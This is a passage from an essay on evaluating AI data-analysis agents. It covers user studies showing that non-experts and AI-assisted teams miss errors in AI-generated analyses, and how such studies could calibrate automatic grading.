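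How much of this applies to data analysis depends on how the code will be used. Documentation and tests hardly matter if the shop's owner wants one average for one decision, but they matter a lot if the bookkeeper will run the code every month. In that case, a grader that checks only this month's number will overrate code that breaks when the file gains a column.

### People who can't check the work

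One weakness of measuring usefulness by asking users is that they may be satisfied with a wrong analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well business users notice mistakes. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals a model's explanations of eight analyses of a television maker's sales. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three participants who found the most problems would earn a bonus.

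No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten people missed some that could have led to a bad decision. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the analysis tried only $1,000. Noticing this takes no technical knowledge, yet only five of the ten people did, the same share as in the bookkeeper's example.

Setting out the analysis in clear steps helped people notice that flaw, and eight of nine did so in a second survey. Only four of nine noticed it when the steps also came with alternative methods. Users can also object to sound work. One participant thought a model should have more data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice. If such a user's opinion decided the grade, a correct analysis would fail.

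These were small groups reading explanations of work by an older model, and they couldn't question the model or inspect the data. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), teams of researchers looked for errors in published social science. Teams working without AI found significantly more major errors than teams that used it. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than those that left most of the work to the AI. Newer agents might do better, but a study that measured only speed would not reveal such a loss.

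### Using small studies to improve automatic grading

User studies are also too slow to replace automatic grading. The 50 sessions in the CORE-Bench experiment could have taken up to 150 hours, and they tested one agent.

Results also go out of date quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up, whereas those of early 2025 slowed them down. It also says that randomly allowing or forbidding AI has become an unreliable way to measure the effect, because some developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

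Differences between users are harder to deal with. In Ma and Ji's class, students who used a wider range of prompting tactics tended to get better grades (a correlation of 0.67), although everyone had the same models to choose from. An average over such a group doesn't describe its strongest or weakest members. A study should report results separately for people with different skills, which requires more participants than any of these data analysis experiments had.

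The risk that users overrate bad work is easier to reduce. Researchers can plant known errors in some of the agent's analyses and count how many each user catches, which estimates m in the formula. An independent expert can check the final results without knowing who used the agent. These checks, together with working times, would measure most of what the bookkeeper needs to know, but not what a missed error would cost her shop.

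A benchmark's makers could do this once, on a sample of tasks, and use the results to set a script's grading rules. If users fix a misplaced column in two minutes, the script can give that answer nearly full credit. If users regularly overlook a wrong unit, the script should fail the answer even when every other step is right.
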